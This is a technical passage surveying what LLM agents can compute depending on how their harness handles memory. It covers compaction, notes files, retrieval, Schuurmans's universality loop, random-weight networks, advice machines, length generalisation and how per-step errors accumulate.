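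## Classifying how an agent handles its memory

Most deployed agents don't move a window through their text the way a Lag system does. They summarise old text, keep notes or search a store, and many combine these methods. Four questions about the harness help to work out what such an agent could compute in principle:

- What persists from one model call to the next? Besides text, this includes any counter or bookmark that the harness keeps.
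- Can any of it grow without limit while the model and the harness stay the same?
- Can the agent get back to old entries, and can it overwrite them?
- Can any of its tools run arbitrary programs?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the system is Turing-complete whatever its model does, because it can run arbitrary programs with unlimited storage. Cui and colleagues therefore exclude tools that allow this from their proofs. They consider only simple context managers, which may store text in structures such as queues and add or remove tokens at the ends, but can keep only a fixed amount of other data.

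Being able to read old entries matters more than being able to overwrite them. Pérez and colleagues' transformer never overwrites anything, but it can simulate a Turing machine because it can always find the latest entry for a tape square. Without overwriting, the memory grows with every step, even if the simulated machine keeps reusing the same ten squares.

### Summarising into a fixed window

An agent with a window of N tokens can summarise its text whenever the window is nearly full. In the version Cui and colleagues analyse, the model reads the whole text and adds the next token while the text has fewer than N − 1 tokens. Once it has more, the context manager gives the model an instruction to summarise, followed by the first N − 1 tokens, and then replaces those tokens with the model's summary. In the simplest case, the summary is a single token.

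With N = 4, such a system can tell whether 11011 contains an even number of 1s. It first replaces 110 with a token for "even", so the text becomes "even", 1, 1. It then replaces these three tokens with "even", because two more 1s don't change the answer. The same method works for a string of any length.

The proof that every system of this kind is a finite automaton has three steps:

1. At any moment, the text consists of a part that the system has already taken in or written, followed by input that it hasn't reached yet. The first part never has more than N tokens.
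2. The system never goes back to input that it has summarised, so all it retains of that input is in the first part.
3. A finite vocabulary allows only finitely many texts of at most N tokens. Each of them, together with the next input, determines what the system does next, so these texts can serve as the states of a finite automaton.

A fixed system that relies on summaries can recognise only regular languages if the summaries fit in its window. Making the summaries or the window longer doesn't change this, although Cui and colleagues point out that the number of states can grow exponentially with the space the system uses.

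### What a summary has to lose

An agent that summarises its text can fail to recognise the language x#x, in which the same string appears on both sides of a separator. A summary of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10^5,000 forms, and there are more strings of 16,610 bits than that. If the agent summarises just before the separator, two different strings u and v must therefore have the same summary, however good the summariser is. The agent then gives the same answer for u#u and v#u, as a finite automaton with too few states would, and gets one of them wrong.

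*KVMem* (2026) applies the same argument to agents in general. If two histories have the same summary but a later question has a different answer for each, the agent cannot answer correctly in both cases. A value in a tool's output may look unimportant when the history is summarized but be crucial an hour later.

How much a summary must contain depends on the questions that may follow. One bit is enough if the only question will be whether the history contains an even number of 1s. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find the minimum for any set of questions. In its model, Alice knows the history but not the question, and she sends a single message to Bob, who must answer the question from that message. The shortest message that keeps Bob's errors below a given rate is exactly as long as the shortest adequate summary, so the paper can use decades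 of results about communication problems.

In one of their examples, an agent lists the software packages that a project uses. Later, the user supplies a list of packages with known security flaws and asks whether the project uses any of them. Since the user might ask about any package, any summary the agent keeps must contain enough information to reconstruct the whole list. For 1,000 packages with 40-bit identifiers, that takes at least 30,000 bits, and the plain list takes 40,000, so summarising saves at most a quarter of the space.

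Some context managers only choose which items to keep, for instance by deleting old tool results, and don't write summaries. This can take more space than summarizing. Suppose an agent has to remember which of 1,024 possible packages occur. A summary can do this in 1,024 bits, one for each possible package. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that a method that can only keep or drop 10-bit package names needs room for 10,240 bits to never make a mistake.

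Real summaries can lose much more than they have to. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service 15,000 items and told it that later questions would only be about whether a given item was among them. The answers after compaction were about as accurate as random guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for such questions, made far fewer errors in the same space.

### From a queue to a rewritable memory

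A queue that loses one token and gains one at every step can do more than a summary, because the model reads each part of the text and writes something in its place before that part is lost. Cui and colleagues prove that this arrangement gives exactly linear space. Linear space is the upper limit because the text never gets longer than the input, so a Turing machine can copy the input to its tape and carry out every step with only a constant amount of extra space.

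A two-token window is enough for linear space, because linear space needs only rules for pairs of symbols, and Cui and colleagues' transformer with a two-token window can follow any such rules. Ordinary attention blends the two tokens, so the design has to separate them again. When the tokens differ, one attention head returns a mixture of about 73% of the first token and 27% of the second, and the other head returns the reverse. Because these proportions are fixed, the next part of the network can recover each token exactly by subtracting a suitable multiple of one mixture from the other.

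To be universal, the system also needs a text that can grow. Cui and colleagues sketch a way to make it grow while the model still writes only one token per call. The context manager calls the model twice for each position of the window, with one marker to request the first output token and another to request the second, and then deletes a single token from the front. This small change is enough to get from linear space to universality.

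A system can be universal if its harness can read and rewrite any part of a growing memory, as Schuurmans's loop with the dictionary shows. Cui and colleagues note that he tested an existing model on the machine's individual steps but didn't construct a transformer to perform them. Their own design for pairs of tokens would provide one. The two tokens in the window would be the state and the symbol, and each possible table entry would have its own output token.

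*Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026), a preprint, adds an intermediate class for agents that divide a task into subtasks, finish each one and return its result to the parent task. If each task can have only a limited number of subtasks, the unfinished tasks form a stack, and the agent is equivalent to a pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with one stack. The table places this class among the others and shows which classes can check whether a string is followed by its reversal or by its copy.

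| What persists between calls | Power | Reversal | Copy (x#x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary that fits in a fixed window | Finite automaton | No | No |
| A stack of unfinished tasks | Pushdown automaton | Yes | No |
| A queue no longer than the input | Linear space | Yes | Yes |
| A growing memory that the system can read and write anywhere | Turing-complete | Yes | Yes |

### Deleting finished reasoning

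Some methods that erase or summarise text have been proved universal, which seems to contradict the result about summaries. *PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) trains models to put markers around each piece of reasoning. On a logic problem, the model might write a start marker, work out what follows if x is true, write a second marker, state the conclusion "this fails", and write an end marker. A program then deletes the working and all three markers, leaving only the conclusion after the earlier text. The pieces can be nested, like procedures in a program that call other procedures. On one type of logic problem with ten variables, deleting the working in this way reduced the longest text from 151,661 tokens to 649.

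Yang and colleagues prove that for every Turing machine there is a transformer of fixed size that can simulate it in this way. If the machine takes T steps and uses S squares of tape, the number of tokens written is proportional to T and the window is proportional to S. The model writes one token for each step and replaces these tokens with a description of the current tape whenever the text becomes twice as long as the description. With 1,000 squares in use, this happens about every 1,000 steps, so the descriptions add only about one token per step. Writing a description after every step would add about 1,000 tokens per step.

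Brösamle and Eckstein analyse a similar method, summarised chain of thought, in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*. The model ends each stretch of reasoning with a summary and starts the next from that summary alone. In their construction, the summary contains the machine's state, the position of each head and everything on the tape.

Both constructions need a window that grows with the tape, whereas Cui and colleagues keep the window constant. This difference explains the apparent contradiction. If the window's length is fixed, either method can simulate only machines whose tape fits in the window, so the system is again a finite automaton.

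The two constructions also differ in what else has to grow. Yang and colleagues keep the size of the network constant, but they use hard attention and need numbers whose precision grows with the logarithm of the space. Brösamle and Eckstein use ordinary softmax attention and need hardly any more precision for a longer tape. They calculate that a common 16-bit number format would be enough for windows of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. But their network's width and number of layers grow with the logarithm of the largest tape the builder wants to allow. One reason is that the network uses binary search to find the symbol last written on a square, which takes one layer for each binary digit of a position.

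*Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) combines PENCIL's deletion rule with an external memory. This could put a system with a fixed window in a higher class, but only if the memory can grow and the model can retrieve what it has stored.

### Compaction, notes, retrieval and paging

Developers of coding agents call automatic summarising "compaction". *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that it is the default in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Tirmazi and colleagues examined the code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found that when a conversation reaches a set length somewhat below the window's limit, Codex sends all of it to the model with a fixed instruction to summarise it. The summary replaces the conversation, so the next compaction summarises text that includes this summary. Agents often keep the full transcript in storage, but the model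 doesn't see it again. An agent with no other memory would therefore be a finite automaton, however large the stored transcript became.

The agent could summarize the full transcript again for every request, but this would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that each request would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes with Claude Fable 5 and a history of 800,000 tokens.

Refining compaction can improve the summaries without changing the class. The coding agent in *AutoCompact* (2026) learns when to compact and always keeps the original task unchanged. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) reports that Gemini CLI prompts the model after each compaction to check whether the summary has lost anything critical. This check may catch an omission, but the corrected summary still has to fit in the window.

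But compaction is rarely a coding agent's only memory. Codex also has tools for running shell commands and editing files. Under the fourth question, the whole agent is Turing-complete even if the model only starts a Python program. Classifying the compaction separately is more informative, because compaction determines what the model itself can remember.

The class of an agent with a notes file depends on how the harness loads the file. If the harness puts the whole file into the window at every step, the file can't outgrow the window and is no better than a summary. The same is true if the agent keeps adding to a log but sees only the latest lines. If the agent can page through the file and change any line, it has a rewritable memory, which can make the agent universal.

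A model with a fixed window can write only finitely many different line numbers, so it can't refer to every line of an unlimited file. Commands such as "next page" and "previous page" solve this problem if the harness stores the current page, as Schuurmans's program stores the position of the head. In practice, a window of several thousand tokens has room for any line number in any file that could exist.

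*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent's memory by a function for reading and a function for writing. Retrieval from a read-only collection, such as a company's manuals, has only the reading function. A fixed window allows only finitely many different queries, and an unchanging collection always gives the same result for the same query. All the results would fit in a finite table that could be built into the automaton, so this kind of retrieval doesn't raise the class. The argument doesn't cover a collection that is itself the input and can have any length. In that case, the class also depends on what the search program can compute.

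Viriyasuthee agrees that retrieval with a finite query adds no power by itself. He shows that an agent can become universal without overwriting old entries if it searches its own growing history and the harness keeps track of its place in that history.

MemGPT, which Charles Packer and colleagues introduced in 2023, borrows paging from operating systems to move text between the context window and a larger store. Cui and colleagues cite it as an example of a system that writes important information to external storage and retrieves it when needed. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) counts it among the systems that search stored text by similarity of meaning. Such a search may not meet the exact-retrieval condition in Chen and Liu's universality theorem, so it is uncertain whether MemGPT belongs in the highest class.

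### Why a higher class may not be better

For most agents, the class is only an upper limit on what they can compute. A rewritable memory makes universality possible, but the model must also carry out every step correctly. Schuurmans could check this because his model received only 29 different prompts, whereas a coding agent may receive a new one at every step.

A low class may be enough for the task. *TraceLab* (2026) found that only 9.7% of the coding sessions it examined included a compaction, so in most of them no information could have been lost in a summary. Brösamle and Eckstein trained a small transformer to solve Sudokus with summarised chain of thought, and it solved 92 of the 100 hardest puzzles in their test set, each of which took between one and nine million tokens. A Sudoku grid has a fixed size, so a finite automaton can in principle solve every puzzle.

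The class also doesn't indicate how many model calls an agent needs. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows that this number can grow at different rates for two agents with the same model and the same capabilities. Schuurmans's two universal systems also differ in this way. The system with the dictionary moves the simulated head one square in a single call, while the system with the queue needs a number of calls that grows with the length of the text.

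## Deciding which part of the system does the computing

If the harness largely determines an agent's class, the model's contribution is unclear. Schuurmans's loop with the dictionary is a good case to examine because we know every prompt the model can receive in it.

### Simpler parts that could replace the model

If a table of the 29 correct answers replaced Flan-U-PaLM in the loop, the system would still be universal, though nobody would say the table can reason or understand language.

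We could even do without the table, because each prompt already contains both instructions for its state, and the model only has to return the right one. A few lines of code could do this by checking whether the last condition reads `1==1`, without any information about U(15,2).

With different prompts, the model doesn't even have to make this choice. We could store the two instructions for state A under the names `A0` and `A1`, and make the whole prompt for state A `@[A@[@[i]]]`. If the head is on square 42 and the square holds a 1, the program turns this prompt into `@[A@[42]]`, then into `@[A1]`, and then into the instruction stored under `A1`. The model then only has to repeat its input. These substitutions go three levels deep instead of two, but a finite automaton can handle any fixed depth. The program and the dictionary can therefore simulate U(15,2) without a language model, even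 if the program uses only the finite-state operations that Schuurmans allowed.

Universality is generally easy to achieve, and people have found it in many unlikely places. For example, a 2023 paper by Hull and Zakharevich proves that flat origami is Turing-complete (listed in the *'computability' directory*, an online reading list). We therefore learn very little about how sophisticated a system's parts are from the fact that it is universal.

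Cui and colleagues point out that an agent that can run Python needs even less from its model. The model could write the same command, "run the user's program", every time, and Python would do the rest of the computing.

A replacement for the model in the queue system has to do more than repeat the first symbol it reads, which would only rotate the string. It has to apply the rules of the universal Lag system, but the rules don't have to be built into it, because Llama's system prompt lists them all.

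| System | A simple part that could replace the model |
|---|---|
| Agent that can run Python | One that always gives the same command |
| Dictionary loop with the prompts above | One that repeats its input |
| Dictionary loop with Schuurmans's prompts | One that picks one of two texts |
| Queue with the rules in the system prompt | One that finds the matching rule in a list and copies its right side |

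### What the frozen model contributes

These points don't refute Schuurmans's theorem. He wanted the model to do as much of the computing as possible, and restricting the program helps. The program can do only simple text processing in each cycle, whereas an unrestricted program could run an entire algorithm between two calls to the model, as Python does for an agent. In the system he built, the model makes every choice between the two rules for a state.

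The theorem is also about a model that already existed, whereas we would build the table to give the 29 answers. Nobody fully understands how the model responds to text in general, but Schuurmans isolated a small part of its behaviour that was reliable enough to run a universal computer. The table shows that this behaviour is simple, but people can still make the frozen model produce it.

A model can also count as the part that does the computing even if a table could replace it. A laptop's processor has a finite number of internal states, so a large enough table could replace that too. The size of the table is more informative. The dictionary loop needs 29 entries and the queue 1,857, but nobody could write out a coding agent's answers in advance without something like the model to produce them. A coding agent's model is therefore much harder to replace than Schuurmans's, even if both systems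 are in the same class.

Universality is a poor answer to the charge that language models are "stochastic parrots", which only stitch together likely patterns from their training text. Poggio and Buchet (2026), in *Are Transformers Just "Stochastic Parrots"?*, answer the charge by arguing that the transformer is a programmable computer. But a system that had only memorised 29 replies could also serve as the controller of a universal machine. Whether language models reason depends on how they produce their answers, which makes no difference to a universality proof.

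### An experiment with untrained networks

Lewandowski and colleagues took the separation of universality from intelligence much further by asking whether a network with random, untrained weights could run the universal Lag system.

A random network does not respond usefully to English or to a list of rules, so they trained a code to represent the Lag system's 249 symbols and the halt symbol instead of using a system prompt. An encoder turns each symbol into a list of numbers, its codeword, and a decoder turns each codeword back into its symbol. Two symbols must not share a codeword.

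For a rule that turns the pair s₁s₂ into t, the network receives the codewords of s₁ and s₂ and produces a list of numbers as long as one codeword. The system rounds this list to the nearest codeword, which must be the one for t. The network must then produce the codeword of the halt symbol. For the 14 rules with two output symbols, it must produce both before halting.

The training changed only the encoder and the decoder. At each update, the researchers tested all 1,857 rules and adjusted the code to reduce the errors, with a limit of 20,000 updates. The random network stayed frozen throughout. They tried three architectures:

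- an attention network with eight heads
- a recurrent network
- a "meta network", whose state is a small linear network that it adjusts with a training step after each symbol, and resets at the start of each new sequence

A single number sets the length of the codewords and the size of each network's internal lists. With codewords of 64 numbers, all three architectures succeeded in every run across 30 random initialisations. Some architectures also succeeded with shorter codewords, and some runs found a valid code after only about 1,000 updates. Below the smallest size that worked for an architecture, the search ran out of updates before finding a valid code, which doesn't prove that none exists.

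Once a code satisfies all 1,857 rules, the usual proof by induction applies. Rounding is essential because it lets the system store an exact codeword after each step, so small numerical errors cannot build up, even over a trillion steps.

*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) also studies networks with random weights, but it examines what they generate when random bits pass through them repeatedly. It argues that, with a suitable set-up, the outputs of recurrent networks approach a universal distribution, in which a string is likely if some short program produces it. The claim is about the average over many random networks as the number of repetitions and the permitted length grow. Lewandowski and colleagues instead make each network run one chosen machine.

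### Does the code do the work?

The random weights do not depend on U(15,2), so everything specific to that machine must come from the code. The code has 250 codewords of 64 numbers each, or 16,000 numbers in total. Choosing one of 250 symbols for each of 1,857 rules takes at most about 15,000 bits, so less than one bit per number would be enough to store the whole table of rules.

But the code can't apply the rules by itself. The encoder gives each symbol the same codeword whatever symbol comes next, while a rule's output can depend on both symbols. Only the random network receives the two codewords together, so it has to combine them. During a run, the system needs the encoder only to translate the input at the start and the decoder only to translate the result at the end. In between, the network works on codewords, and the system rounds each of the network's outputs.

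How much the network has to do depends on the rules. Suppose it only multiplied each codeword by a fixed table of numbers and added the results. Each possible output's score in the search for the nearest codeword would then be the sum of one part from the first symbol, one from the second and a constant. This is enough for the earlier toy system, where the first symbol determines the letter and the second determines whether it has a star.

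A network that only adds up a contribution from each symbol cannot follow a rule such as "write p if the two symbols match and q if they differ". With the symbols a and b, p would have to score higher than q for aa and bb, and lower for ab and ba. The total lead of p over q would then be positive for the first two inputs and negative for the last two. But whatever code is used for the symbols, the two totals must be equal, because each pair of inputs has a and b once in each position.

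Real attention and recurrent networks can do more than add, even with random weights. They may not need to in this experiment, because many rules of the universal Lag system only move marks around the queue and may resemble the toy system's rules. One could check by training a code for a network that only adds. If that code also satisfied all 1,857 rules, little of the computing could be credited to the random networks. Lewandowski and colleagues do not report such a test.

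The code also makes "untrained" a slight overstatement. In an ordinary language model, the list of numbers that represents each token is part of the trained weights. The code plays the same role here, so one could also say that the researchers trained the model's vocabulary and left the rest random. Their result is still surprising, because the part of the network that combines symbols needs no training. But a random network can be used as a universal computer only after someone finds the code, and that search requires the correct output of every rule.

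### Programmability and failures of prompting

Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes language models more programmable, meaning that people can more easily get them to do a particular computation. It doesn't make them more expressive, since they are universal before training begins. A trained model can follow instructions in English, whereas an untrained network needs a specially constructed code. Schuurmans (2025) likewise said in a conference talk, *Language Models and Computation*, that combining informal language and formal computation in one model "does not change what is computable" but offers new ways to get the behaviour one wants.

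They interpret much of modern training this way. Fine-tuning on instructions and human feedback spares users some of the work of writing careful prompts. Developers train reasoning models with automatically checked rewards to write a long chain of thought, and these models learn to search for better prompts by themselves.

The more controversial part of Lewandowski and colleagues' argument is that a universal model's failures are failures of prompting. They apply this claim to reports that language models cannot plan, reason logically or mathematically, or correct their own reasoning without external feedback.

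Schuurmans had trouble getting a model to follow "if, then, else" instructions, but the same weights handled all 29 cases once he rewrote them as "if, then". Someone who had tested only the first version might have concluded that the model couldn't follow conditional instructions. A few failed prompts are weak evidence that no prompt will work, and people who say a model can "never" do something computable usually have no proof.

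A suitable prompt can exist without anyone being able to find it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens, too many to try them all. An algorithm can't check every candidate in advance either, because for a universal system that would require solving the halting problem. The automated search for Llama's system prompt could rely on a correct answer for every rule, but someone who asks a model to plan a project usually doesn't have a correct plan to compare with.

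The prompt may also contain the solution. Suppose Llama fails at a puzzle about stacking blocks. A programmer could write an algorithm that solves such puzzles, translate it into the code for U(15,2), and put it in the queue. Given enough time, Llama would then solve the puzzle by looking up rules in a list. But the programmer supplied the method, and the same Llama might still fail if it were given only a description of the puzzle. A researcher who says that Llama can't plan probably means that it fails when given only the description.

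If a universal system fails only because it received the wrong input, then the same can be said of an untrained network that produces gibberish when asked for the capital of France. This may be true, but it is equally true of every universal system and every computable task, so it can't explain why one model fails where another succeeds. If all such differences count as differences in programmability, then programmability includes nearly everything people mean by a model's ability.

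Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge some of these difficulties, noting that a suitable prompt may be long and have little structure, and that computational complexity limits what people can elicit in practice. Their argument counters the claim that language models are inherently incapable of some computation, but not the claim that a particular model fails at a task with the prompts a competent user would try, which is what most tests measure.

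Some failures come from missing information rather than from computation or prompting. No prompt will get a model to report this morning's exchange rate if the rate is in neither its weights nor its input. The information has to come from outside, and some computer scientists have argued that such exchanges with the world can make a system more powerful than a Turing machine.

### Interactive machines with advice

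Turing's machine receives all its input at the start, works alone and then stops. Modern computer systems often run indefinitely, receive new input that depends on their earlier output, and get new software as they run. In *Large Language Models and the Extended Church-Turing Thesis*, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2024) argue that a more general machine, the interactive Turing machine with advice, can model all effective information processing of this kind.

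An interactive Turing machine reads a stream of symbols and keeps the contents of its tape from one symbol to the next, so its responses can depend on earlier input. Advice is an extra string on a separate tape. It may depend on the length of the input but not on its content, so all inputs of length 10 get the same advice. In the interactive version, new advice can arrive with each new input symbol. The definition doesn't require the advice to be computable.

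Without that requirement, a short advice string can let a Turing machine solve the halting problem. Suppose 600 of the 1,024 possible 10-bit programs eventually halt, and the advice for length 10 is that number. The machine can run all 1,024 programs side by side until 600 have stopped. The other 424 will run forever, so the machine can then answer the halting problem for any program of that length. The same method works for every length n with n + 1 bits of advice, but no algorithm can compute the right number for every n.

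Wiedermann and van Leeuwen agree that a single fixed language model is only a finite automaton that produces output. They therefore consider a "lineage", an endless sequence of models in which the next model takes over when the current one reaches its limits or a new version is available. They sketch a proof that lineages are exactly as powerful as interactive Turing machines with advice. To simulate a lineage, the machine receives a full description of each new model as advice and runs it. In the other direction, each model in the lineage simulates the machine until the tape gets too long or new advice arrives, and then a larger model continues.

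The models in this second part are enormous lookup tables. Each "word" in a model's vocabulary is an entire tape configuration, and the model learns which configuration follows which. By the paper's estimate, the size of the model grows exponentially with the length of the tape, so a tape of only 100 squares requires on the order of 10³⁰ entries or more.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen conclude that lineages have "super-Turing" power. They say this means only that an interactive Turing machine without advice cannot simulate every lineage, not that lineages can solve undecidable problems. That disclaimer is hard to reconcile with their theorem. The theorem covers every possible advice string, so it implies that some lineage would answer the halting problem correctly, because each of its models would have the right number built in. Such a lineage exists mathematically, like the family of circuits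 that solves a version of the halting problem, but no algorithm could build it.

The extra power comes entirely from not specifying how each new model is produced. If a fixed training algorithm produced every model from the previous one and a fixed collection of data, an ordinary Turing machine could run that algorithm and so simulate the whole lineage. Engineers do change the algorithms and add new data, but people have built only finitely many models, and one Turing machine could contain descriptions of all of them. No finite record of what language models have done could therefore show that they compute more than a Turing machine can.

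The paper's broadest conclusion, that no classical Turing machine can generate knowledge, has the same gap. That conclusion follows only if generating knowledge depends on a sequence of models that no algorithm could produce, and the theorem gives no reason to believe that it does. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen call their paper "pre-formal" and only outline most of the proofs.

### New information and stronger algorithms

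A thermostat can respond to the temperature of a particular room, which no isolated Turing machine can do. It needs only a thermometer and two states, "on" and "off". Its advantage comes from having information that the Turing machine lacks, not from a more powerful algorithm. A Turing machine with the same readings on its tape could make the same decisions.

Interaction alone does not let an agent compute more than a Turing machine can. Suppose an agent with a computable harness and deterministic decoding exchanges a thousand messages with people and tools. If we write all the incoming messages on a tape in order, a Turing machine can compute every reply the agent gave. This is true even if the messages were impossible to predict or the agent's questions influenced them, because each reply is a computable function of what the agent had received by then. To exceed a Turing machine in the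 usual sense, the agent would need an outside source that reliably answered questions no algorithm can answer, such as whether an arbitrary program halts, and the additional power would come from that source.

External feedback can therefore save an agent work or give it information it didn't have. When the repair agent runs a test on the accounting program, the result usually follows from code and data the agent already has. The agent could in principle have worked out the result by simulating the program itself, so the test only saves it the effort and the risk of a mistake. But if the test fetches the current exchange rate from a bank's server, the agent could not have worked out the rate from its files, however much memory and computing it had.

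## Checking that the computation can be learned, stays correct and is affordable

Schuurmans wrote his prompts by hand, but a network that has to learn a whole algorithm usually learns only from examples of inputs and correct outputs. Training gradually adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors, and may never find weights that work for inputs of every length.

### Learning to use a memory

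Gradient descent, the usual training method, calculates how a small change to each weight would change the error. This is awkward with an ordinary tape, because the head can't be partway between two squares. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, solved the problem with "blurry" reading and writing. At each step, their network divides its attention among all the memory locations and reads the average of their contents, weighted by attention. If a location that holds a 1 gets 90% of the attention and a location that holds a 0 gets the rest, the network reads 0.9. A small change to the network's weights then makes a small change to what it reads.

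The network can find a memory location by its contents or move a short distance from the last location it used, as a tape head does. Each move tends to spread its attention over neighbouring locations, so the network also needs an operation that sharpens the attention again.

Graves and colleagues trained the network to copy sequences of up to 20 random items, then tested it on longer ones. It copied 50 items with very few mistakes. With 120, it wrote one item twice, which pushed everything after it back by one place. A standard recurrent network without the memory got rapidly worse beyond 20 items. When the researchers examined how the network used its memory, they found that it stored each item in the next free location, returned to the start and read the items out in order, as a program written by a person might do. The memory had only 128 locations, so the network would have overwritten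 the start of any longer sequence. A successor from 2016, the differentiable neural computer, could also track which locations were free and in what order it had filled them.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, tested on a much larger scale whether the type of memory determines what a network learns. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks languages by the machine needed to recognise them, from finite automata through automata with a stack to Turing machines. They trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks with inputs of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on inputs of 41 to 500 symbols. Some of the recurrent networks had a stack or a tape. The table shows the percentage of output symbols each type of network got right on six of the tasks, in the best of ten training runs. Guessing would score 20% on sorting and 50% on the others.

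| Task | Recurrent | LSTM (recurrent, with gates) | Recurrent with stack | Recurrent with tape | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number of 1s even? | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52 |
| Reverse a string | 62 | 61 | 100 | 100 | 62 |
| Write a string twice | 50 | 58 | 53 | 100 | 53 |
| Add binary numbers | 50 | 56 | 53 | 100 | 54 |
| Multiply binary numbers | 50 | 53 | 53 | 59 | 52 |
| Sort symbols | 28 | 99 | 78 | 71 | 92 |

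A stack helped only with reversing a string, while a tape helped with both reversing and repeating one, which matches the theory well. The tape was not enough for multiplication, probably because the network could take only a fixed number of steps per symbol, and multiplying long numbers takes more. For some types of network, more training data made no difference on the harder tasks, even though they fitted the short examples perfectly.

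The transformers couldn't tell whether the number of 1s was even, although the circuit bounds for one pass allow this. Delétang and colleagues suspect that the failure comes from the labels that mark each token's position. Inputs of 150 symbols contain positions that never occurred in training, and the transformers' internal values for such inputs looked completely different from those for inputs of 40 symbols.

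This study is good evidence that a suitable memory makes some algorithms easier to learn, but it doesn't directly test a language model with a notes file. Only the recurrent networks had a stack or a tape, and the transformers in the main experiment answered without reading back any of their own output. A network's failure on a task shows only that this training procedure didn't find suitable weights. Delétang and colleagues say they can't rule out that such weights exist.

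### Teaching a transformer to rewrite a tape

Transformers do better when they learn to use their own text as the tape. Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, trained a transformer to solve problems by repeatedly copying a line of text with a few small changes, in the way that a Turing machine's tape changes from one step to the next. In their format, the sum 27 + 45 would look like this:

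| Line | What has happened |
|---|---|
| `27+45` | The problem |
| `2h+4f (1,2)` | 7 + 5 = 12, so carry 1 and write 2 |
| `c+e (0,72)` | 2 + 4 + 1 = 7, so carry 0 and write 7 in front of the 2 |
| `72` | The answer |

The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the place that the calculation has reached.

The model was small, with 150 million parameters. After training on numbers of up to 50 digits, it added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy. It also multiplied 100-digit numbers by one-digit and three-digit numbers with 97% accuracy. Position labels were important here too. Some attention heads could attend only to the few nearest tokens, and the others attended to the whole window without position labels, so longer inputs didn't introduce unfamiliar positions.

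In another experiment, Hou and colleagues generated ten random Turing machines, each with 5 states and 15 symbols, and trained transformers to carry out one step of each. The transformers were trained on tapes of up to 50 symbols, but they were almost perfect on tapes two to three times as long.

These results have limits. People designed the format, and the training examples contained every intermediate line. Accuracy on long inputs varied considerably with the random initial weights. The model also read only its most recent 500 tokens. A line for two 100-digit numbers takes about 200 tokens, so the previous line is still in the window when the model copies it, but it wouldn't be for 500-digit numbers.

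Hou and colleagues add that the experiment with random machines tests single steps, and that errors might accumulate over a longer run. A short test can't settle whether they do. The addition experiment used 288 examples for each length, and even a model that gets all 288 right could have a true error rate as high as 1%.

### How long the training examples must be

Training on long enough inputs might solve the length problem. Can we compute, from a model's size, a length N such that if the model gives the right answer for every input of up to N symbols, it also does so for all longer inputs?

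*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that the way a transformer rounds its numbers determines whether an algorithm can compute a training length N that guarantees correct answers on longer inputs. The proof assumes ideal training, in which the learner sees every input up to length N and fits them all perfectly. If the transformer rounds everywhere except inside attention, where its precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, no algorithm can compute such an N, even for transformers with only two layers.

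The proof uses equations that need whole-number solutions, such as x² + y² = z². A two-layer transformer of this kind can check whether a text encodes a solution to a given equation. The number of x's in the text gives the value of x, and likewise for the other variables. Multiplication is the hardest part. To express x · y = z, the text arranges its z's in blocks, with as many blocks as there are y's and as many z's in each block as there are x's, and the transformer compares the counts.

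If the equation has no solution, this transformer rejects every text, just like one that always answers "no". If the smallest solution is very large, the two transformers differ only on texts long enough to contain it. An algorithm that could compute N would therefore give a limit on how far to search before concluding that an equation has no solution. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can decide, for all such equations, whether a solution exists.

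Rounding inside attention as well makes N computable, but N can grow exponentially with the size of the model. Yang and colleagues give the example of a one-layer transformer with p bits of precision that can recognise texts containing at least 2ᵖ copies of the letter a. With p = 16, no text shorter than 65,536 letters distinguishes it from a transformer that always answers "no". *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) likewise proves that two fixed-precision transformers must agree on every text if they agree on all texts up to a certain length. The idea is that it takes texts of roughly this length to put the transformers in every state they can be in.

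These theorems are about the worst case and certainty, so they don't imply that training will fail on a task such as addition. In practice, the length of the examples can matter more than the size of the model. Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Nogueira and colleagues that found that models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters all failed to add 20-digit numbers after training on 15 digits. Training on 30 digits was enough for some success with 60-digit numbers.

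A loop with an external memory can avoid the problem if the model's prompts stay short, as they do in Schuurmans's loop. But this works only if someone has first divided the task into steps of limited size.

### How small errors add up

If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result, then a run of T steps succeeds with probability pᵀ. At 99.99% per step, a run of 10,000 steps has a 37% chance of succeeding. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve this formula for T, showing that a system can take ln(s)/ln(p) steps before its chance of success falls to s.

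| Success rate per step | Steps with an even chance of no error | Chance of 10,000 steps without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 693 | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | about 6,900 | 37% |
| 99.9999% | about 693,000 | 99% |

For an even chance of completing a million steps, the error rate per step has to be about 7 in 10 million. Sinha and colleagues emphasise an encouraging consequence of the same arithmetic. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny improvement on a test of single steps, but it lets a model complete tasks ten times as long.

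The formula doesn't suit a loop like Schuurmans's, which uses deterministic decoding and a small set of prompts, because such a loop either never makes a mistake or fails the first time it reaches a prompt the model gets wrong. Most agents keep receiving new prompts, so for them p is roughly the proportion they handle correctly.

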